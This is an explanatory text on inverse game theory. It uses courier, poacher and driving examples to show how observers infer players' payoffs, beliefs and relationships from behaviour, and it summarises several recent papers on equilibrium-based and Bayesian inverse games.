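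As in the single-agent case, the observed behaviour would also fit an inspector who didn't care about anything. In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) recommend estimating the whole set of payoffs that fit the players' behaviour and choosing among them later. For example, an observer who then learned that the game was symmetric could discard all the asymmetric payoffs.

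Estimating this set can be impossible if the players are in exact equilibrium. Suppose the inspector never leaves the north road and the courier always goes east. The courier must like going east at least as much as going north, and may like it much more. But if the courier goes north once in 10,000 mornings, he must like the two roads exactly equally, because a player in equilibrium never takes a worse option. A record of 1,000 mornings would probably look the same in both cases. Barbara and colleagues prove that no amount of data can guarantee a good estimate unless every action a player uses has some minimum frequency.

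The problem becomes manageable if the observer assumes only that no player could gain more than a small amount, α, by switching. If the courier goes north on a fraction π of mornings and loses g each time, the average loss is πg, so g can be at most α/π. If α is 0.01, a courier who goes north on 1% of mornings could be losing up to 1 each time, and one who does so on 10% could be losing up to 0.1. The set of possible payoffs now changes gradually with the courier's behaviour. A smaller α gives a narrower set but requires more observations.

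### Players who make mistakes

In a quantal response equilibrium, every player is Boltzmann-rational given the others' actual choice probabilities. If both players have the same beta and the inspector gets 2 for a stop on the north road, the equilibrium is as follows.

| Beta | Inspector goes north | Courier goes north |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 59% | 46% |
| 5 | 56% | 35% |
| Unlimited (Nash equilibrium) | 50% | 33% |

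The inspector's own behaviour now provides evidence about the bonus, because an inspector who sometimes makes mistakes goes north more often when stops there are worth more. It also shows what the inspector is trying to do, since with a beta of 1, an inspector who wanted to avoid the courier would go north only 32% of the time.

As with a single agent, the scale of the payoffs can't be inferred if beta is unknown. A player who chooses one of two actions 73% of the time could have a beta of 1 and an average payoff 1 higher from that action than from the other, or a beta of 2 and an average payoff 0.5 higher.

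The observer can tell these explanations apart by making an offer whose value to the player is known. Suppose the observer offers the player 0.5 to take the other action, and the opponent doesn't find out. The player with a beta of 1 would still choose the original action 62% of the time, while the player with a beta of 2 would choose each action half the time.

Even when beta is known, there may be too few equations to find every payoff. The probabilities of a player's actions give one equation for each action after the first. If each of two players has ten actions, that makes 18 equations, but there are 100 combinations of actions whose payoffs must be found. In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) therefore assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of known features. They study zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and prove that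 the weights are unique if and only if there are as many independent equations as weights.

Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, extend this approach to players whose beta is unknown. They describe rationality by the temperature, which is 1 divided by beta, and assume that both players have the same one. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate how often each player takes each action.
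2. Find the weights, divided by the temperature, that best explain those frequencies.
3. Use an assumed value for the length of the list of weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) to separate the weights from the temperature.

Suppose there are two features and the second step gives 3 and 4, a vector of length 5. If the true weights have length 1, the temperature is 0.2 and the weights are 0.6 and 0.8. If they have length 2, the temperature is 0.4 and the weights are 1.2 and 1.6. The ratio of the weights is the same in both cases, so an observer who assumes the wrong length still learns how much the players care about one feature relative to the other. But the value of beta depends on the assumed length as much as on the players' behaviour.

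Virk and colleagues tested the method on random zero-sum games with ten actions per player, five features and a temperature of 2. They compared it with a method that requires the observer to specify the temperature. The table shows the average distance between the estimated and true weights after 10,000 rounds.

| What the observer assumed | Error |
|---|---|
| The correct length of the weights | 0.12 |
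| The correct temperature | 0.14 |
| A temperature of 1 | 0.50 |
| A temperature of 4 | 1.04 |

Virk and colleagues take the two larger errors as evidence that observers need to estimate the temperature. But the true weights had a length of 1, so halving them produces an error of 0.5 and doubling them an error of 1. Nearly all of the extra error therefore comes from getting the scale of the weights wrong. An observer who only wanted to know the relative importance of the features would have lost little by assuming the wrong temperature. The new method was also given the true length, which real observers usually wouldn't know.

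### Several equilibria

Suppose two couriers arrive at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge. If one goes and the other waits, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both go or both wait, neither crosses and both get 0. In one equilibrium the northbound courier always goes first, and in another the southbound courier does. In a third, each courier goes with probability 2/3, so neither crosses in five meetings out of nine.

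An observer who knew all of these payoffs still couldn't predict who would go first. And an observer who always saw the northbound courier go first might conclude that this courier was in more of a hurry, when both were just following a local custom.

Combining records from different places can also mislead an observer. Suppose the northbound courier always goes first in one town and the southbound courier always goes first in another. In a sample with equal numbers of meetings from the two towns, each courier goes first half the time. If the couriers were choosing independently at that rate, half of their meetings would fail, but none do. The methods above assume that the players choose independently and that all the data come from one equilibrium, so an observer should first check whether the players' choices are correlated in the combined records.

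Zero-sum games are easier in this respect because they have only one quantal response equilibrium for each finite beta. Other games may have several when beta is high. Barbara and colleagues repeat a warning from Freihaut and Ramponi that a policy calculated from nearly correct payoffs may do very badly in the real game if that game has more than one equilibrium. For example, a newcomer who knew exactly what the couriers wanted but had learned the wrong town's custom would wait at the bridge while the other courier waited too.

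### Players who misjudge one another

In an equilibrium, each player has correct expectations about how the others will behave, but real players may not, especially when they have just met. If both couriers wait at the bridge because each thinks the other is making an urgent delivery, an observer who assumes they understand each other will probably conclude that neither wants to cross.

Level-k reasoning is one way to model such mistakes. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, a level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player chooses the best response to a level-1 player, and so on. Suppose that, in the game with the inspector, level-0 players always go north. A courier who wants to avoid the inspector then goes east at levels 1 and 2, but north at levels 3 and 4. A level-1 courier who wanted to meet the inspector would also go north. The observer therefore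 needs to know the courier's level to interpret the turn, and can infer it along with the courier's goal, in the same way as a planning budget.

Another approach is the interactive POMDP, which extends the partially observable Markov decision process used in the food-truck model. Each player is uncertain about the physical situation and about what the other player wants, believes and expects. The other player's expectations include a model of the first player, which may include a model of the second, and so on. Modellers stop at a chosen depth and assume that the player modelled there follows a simple rule. The number of possibilities can grow quickly with depth. For example, ten possible models at each of three depths give 1,000 combinations.

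In *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*, Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025) drop the usual assumption that players know one another's objectives. Each player has its own objective and an estimate of every other player's. It calculates an equilibrium as if those estimates were correct and common knowledge, then carries out its own part of that equilibrium. The observer looks for the objectives and estimates that best explain what all the players did. This means inferring four things instead of two when there are two players, and 100 instead of ten when there are ten.

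Khan and colleagues' main example has two simulated cars on a two-lane road. Both drivers want to be in the same lane, but one starts in the other lane and has to change lanes. The 64 simulations varied where each driver thought the other wanted to go. The lane change went smoothly when both drivers were right. Large errors often led to a deadlock, in which the cars drove side by side and neither let the other in. With smaller errors, the driver sometimes changed lanes aggressively, or the deadlock eventually ended.

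They then tried to infer the drivers' objectives, and their estimates of each other's objectives, in one of the deadlocks that ended. At first, their method inferred that each driver thought the other was aiming for the middle of the road. This explained the deadlock but was wrong. The middle of the road was also the method's starting guess, so it had probably learned very little by then. When the second car began to change lanes, the method quickly and correctly inferred what its driver believed about the first. It never fully recovered what the first driver believed about the second, because that belief no longer affected how the first driver drove once the cars had separated.

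The usual method, which assumes that drivers know each other's objectives, also found the correct target lanes eventually, but it couldn't explain the deadlock as a misunderstanding. The more flexible model can always fit the data at least as well, because it includes the usual model as a special case, so a better fit alone is weak evidence that the players misunderstood each other. The evidence would be stronger if the players changed their behaviour when told what the others wanted. For example, if the two couriers at the bridge were waiting out of politeness, one of them should cross after learning that the other isn't in a hurry.

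### When an agent knows it is being watched

An agent that knows someone is drawing conclusions from its behaviour may act differently to influence those conclusions. At the second depot, going north saves two minutes on a trip to shop A and adds one minute to a trip to shop B. With a beta of 1 and equal priors, an observer who sees the courier turn east infers only a 14% probability that they are going to shop A. If a rival is following the courier to find out which shop they supply, a courier bound for shop A can mislead the rival by turning east, which makes the trip two minutes longer.

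This works less well if the rival suspects it. Suppose half of the couriers bound for shop A disguise their destination by always turning east. The probability that a courier is bound for shop A is then 43% after a turn east and 62%, instead of 77%, after a turn north, so both turns are less informative. If couriers bound for shop A turned north as often as those bound for shop B, the rival would learn nothing from the turns. This would lengthen their trips by about 1.2 minutes on average, so they would do it only if secrecy was worth more to them than the added time.

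The courier may instead want to make the destination obvious, for example to a colleague waiting at shop A. Suppose two routes to shop A are equally quick, but one of them would add five minutes to a trip to shop B. A courier who isn't trying to communicate takes each route to shop A half the time. If the colleague sees this courier take the route that is slower for shop B, the colleague can be 99% sure that the courier is going to shop A. A courier who wants the colleague to know can always take that route to shop A. Once the colleague expects this, the other route becomes good evidence that the courier is going to shop B.

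To interpret an agent that knows it is being watched, the observer therefore has to consider what the agent gains or loses from the observer's conclusions. Otherwise, a courier hiding a trip to shop A looks like one going to shop B, or like a bad navigator.

The observer can also choose its own actions to learn more about the other player. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study games in which a leader chooses a policy and a follower responds to it. They prove that in some games, the leader can't learn how to act well by watching responses to a single policy, no matter how long it watches.

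Suppose rangers divide their time between two sites, and a poacher gets 1 more unit of utility from the first site when both are equally risky. The rangers don't know how much the poacher minds getting caught. If they spend half their time at each site, the risk is the same at both, so a poacher with a beta of 1 goes to the first site 73% of the time, however much they mind. Now suppose the rangers spend 80% of their time at the first site. The poacher still goes there 60% of the time if getting caught lowers their utility by 1, but only 20% of the time if it lowers it by 4. The rangers can therefore learn how much the poacher minds getting caught by patrolling unevenly, which they couldn't do by patrolling evenly, however long they watched.

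In Bergerault and colleagues' method, the leader keeps changing its policy to get informative responses. They prove that the leader's expected loss from misestimating payoffs is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the loss takes about four times as many rounds. No method can improve on this rate in the hardest games.

Their analysis assumes that the follower responds to each policy according to the Boltzmann rule, without considering later rounds. A poacher who knew that the rangers were learning might avoid the better site for a while to draw them away from it. The rangers would then overestimate how much the poacher minded the risk, or underestimate how much the poacher liked the site.

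### Acting while the others' aims are uncertain

A player often has to act before it knows what the others want. Suppose a driver at a junction thinks there is a 10% chance that an oncoming car will turn left across their path. Yielding has a utility of −3. Going first has a utility of 0 if the other car continues straight and −100 if it turns, so the expected utility of going first is −10. A driver who considered both possibilities would therefore yield, but one who relied on the most probable goal would go first.

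In *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in 1,500 simulated trials at an intersection, where a robot car met another car that was equally likely to turn left or go straight. They had trained a neural network on 560 simulated interactions, without labels for the cars' destinations. During each test, the network used the other car's recent movements to produce 1,000 samples from an approximate posterior over that car's destination in about 7 milliseconds.

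They compared five ways of choosing the robot's actions. The table shows the percentage of trials with a collision when the other car turned left. A trial counted as a collision if the cars came closer than they ever did when the robot knew the other car's destination, so some of these would have been near misses.

| How the robot chose its actions | Other car arrived first | Robot arrived first |
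|---|---|---|
| Considered the whole posterior | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Used the most probable destination | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Used the best-fitting destination, ignoring the prior | 17.1% | 7.6% |
| The same, but started its search from a sample of the prior | 16.3% | 6.0% |
| Sampled from the prior, ignoring the other car's movements | 17.8% | 7.6% |

The biggest improvement came from combining the prior with the other car's movements. Before the other car reached the intersection, many destinations explained its movements equally well, so choosing one by fit alone was almost arbitrary and hardly safer than ignoring the movements.

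The benefit of considering the whole posterior instead of only the most probable destination is less certain. The percentages in the first column are consistent with 129 trials for each method, in which case the top two rows differ by a single collision. The second column, which seems to represent 580 trials, is better evidence. When the other car went straight, considering the whole posterior sometimes made the robot slightly too cautious.

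These were favourable conditions for learning a prior, because the training and test cars came from the same simulator and chose their destinations in the same way. A robot that learned its prior in one city might be overconfident in another where drivers turn left more often.

Jain and colleagues also give an example in which one player prevents another from revealing its preferences. Two cars are driving in a single lane, and the observer wants to know how fast the driver behind would like to go. If the car in front is faster, the driver behind can go at their preferred speed, and the posterior is narrow. If the car in front is slower, the driver behind has to match its speed, and the posterior stays close to the prior. In that case, an observer who ignored the car in front would wrongly conclude that the driver behind likes to go slowly.

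Other evidence can help when movements are uninformative. In another test, all cars that turned left were blue and all that went straight were red, so colour worked like a turn signal. When the other car turned left and arrived first, the collision rate was 1.6% for a robot that saw only movements and zero for one that also saw an image.

### Playing well without knowing what the opponent wants

A player can succeed in a game without inferring anything about the opponent. In the original game, where every stop is worth 1, an inspector who tosses a coin each morning will stop the courier half the time, whatever the courier does. If the courier also chooses at random, an inspector who understands the courier perfectly can't do any better.

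The difference appears when the opponent is predictable. If the courier goes north on 70% of mornings, an inspector who notices can go north every day and stop the van 70% of the time, while one who tosses a coin still stops it only half the time. But this shows only that the inspector has noticed a habit. To test whether the inspector understands what the courier wants, one could change the courier's payoffs and ask the inspector to predict the courier's next move.

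Similarly, a language model's high score in a well-known game is weak evidence that it can model its opponent, because it may have learned the standard strategy from text. An evaluator could ask it to predict the opponent's moves and score those predictions separately from its results in the game. The model might predict well but play badly if it doesn't use its predictions when it chooses a move.

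### People who plan together

The players so far have each pursued their own payoffs. Friends, couples and colleagues often act together, and what they do can depend on their relationship as well as on what they want. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, give the example of two people who share several dishes at a food truck and take bites from the same items. This could be because they both wanted variety, but most people would also conclude that they are close friends or partners.

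Chen and colleagues treat the pair as a single "we-agent" with shared goals and knowledge, which chooses actions in proportion to their utility. An action's cost has two parts:

cost = effort + risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Intimacy runs from 0 for a formal relationship to 1 for a very close one. Risk is how much the action exposes the two people to each other, for example through physical contact. The number γ determines how quickly discomfort falls as intimacy rises.

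Suppose two people have one burrito. They can take bites from it in turn, fetch a knife and cut it, or go without. Eating is worth 3, fetching the knife takes an effort of 2, and taking bites in turn has a risk of 4. If γ is 1, the discomfort of taking bites in turn is 0.4 for a close pair (intimacy 0.9) and 3.6 for a formal pair (intimacy 0.1). The table shows what an observer should conclude from seeing them take bites in turn, if the two kinds of pair are equally common and beta is 1.

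| Situation | Probability if close | Probability if formal | Posterior that they are close |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knife is available | 78% | 13% | 86% |
| There is no knife | 93% | 35% | 72% |
| There is no knife and eating is worth 6 | More than 99% | 92% | 52% |

Sharing is good evidence of a close relationship when the pair could easily have avoided it, but almost no evidence when they were very hungry and had no alternative. An observer who already knows that their relationship is formal can instead infer that they were very hungry or couldn't find a knife.

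Chen and colleagues tested the model in six experiments with 1,554 participants, who read short stories about pairs of people in everyday situations. In some, participants knew the relationship and judged how much the pair wanted something. In others, they knew what the pair wanted and judged the relationship. Sometimes they also inferred the physical circumstances, such as how much effort an alternative would have taken. Most of the stories were about food, but one study tested other kinds of exposure. A language model generated other things the pair could have done and rated each option for effort, risk and how well it would satisfy the pair's goal.

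They compared the full model with one that left out discomfort and another that left out effort and the value of the goal. They fitted each model to all but one of the stories in an experiment and tested its predictions on the remaining one. They report that the full model captured people's judgements about desires, circumstances and relationships. They registered their plans in advance, but the reported results include a later change to the model, which gives more weight to alternatives relevant to the question. They again compared the model with people's judgements, not with the truth about real relationships.

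An observer who treats two people as one agent doesn't have to work out how they reached a decision. This is reasonable if the two know each other well and want the same thing, but it could mislead the observer if they don't. For example, someone who hates sharing food may accept a bite from their manager because refusing would be awkward. The observer would take this as a sign that the two are close, whereas a model with separate payoffs could represent the person's reluctance and the manager's failure to notice it.
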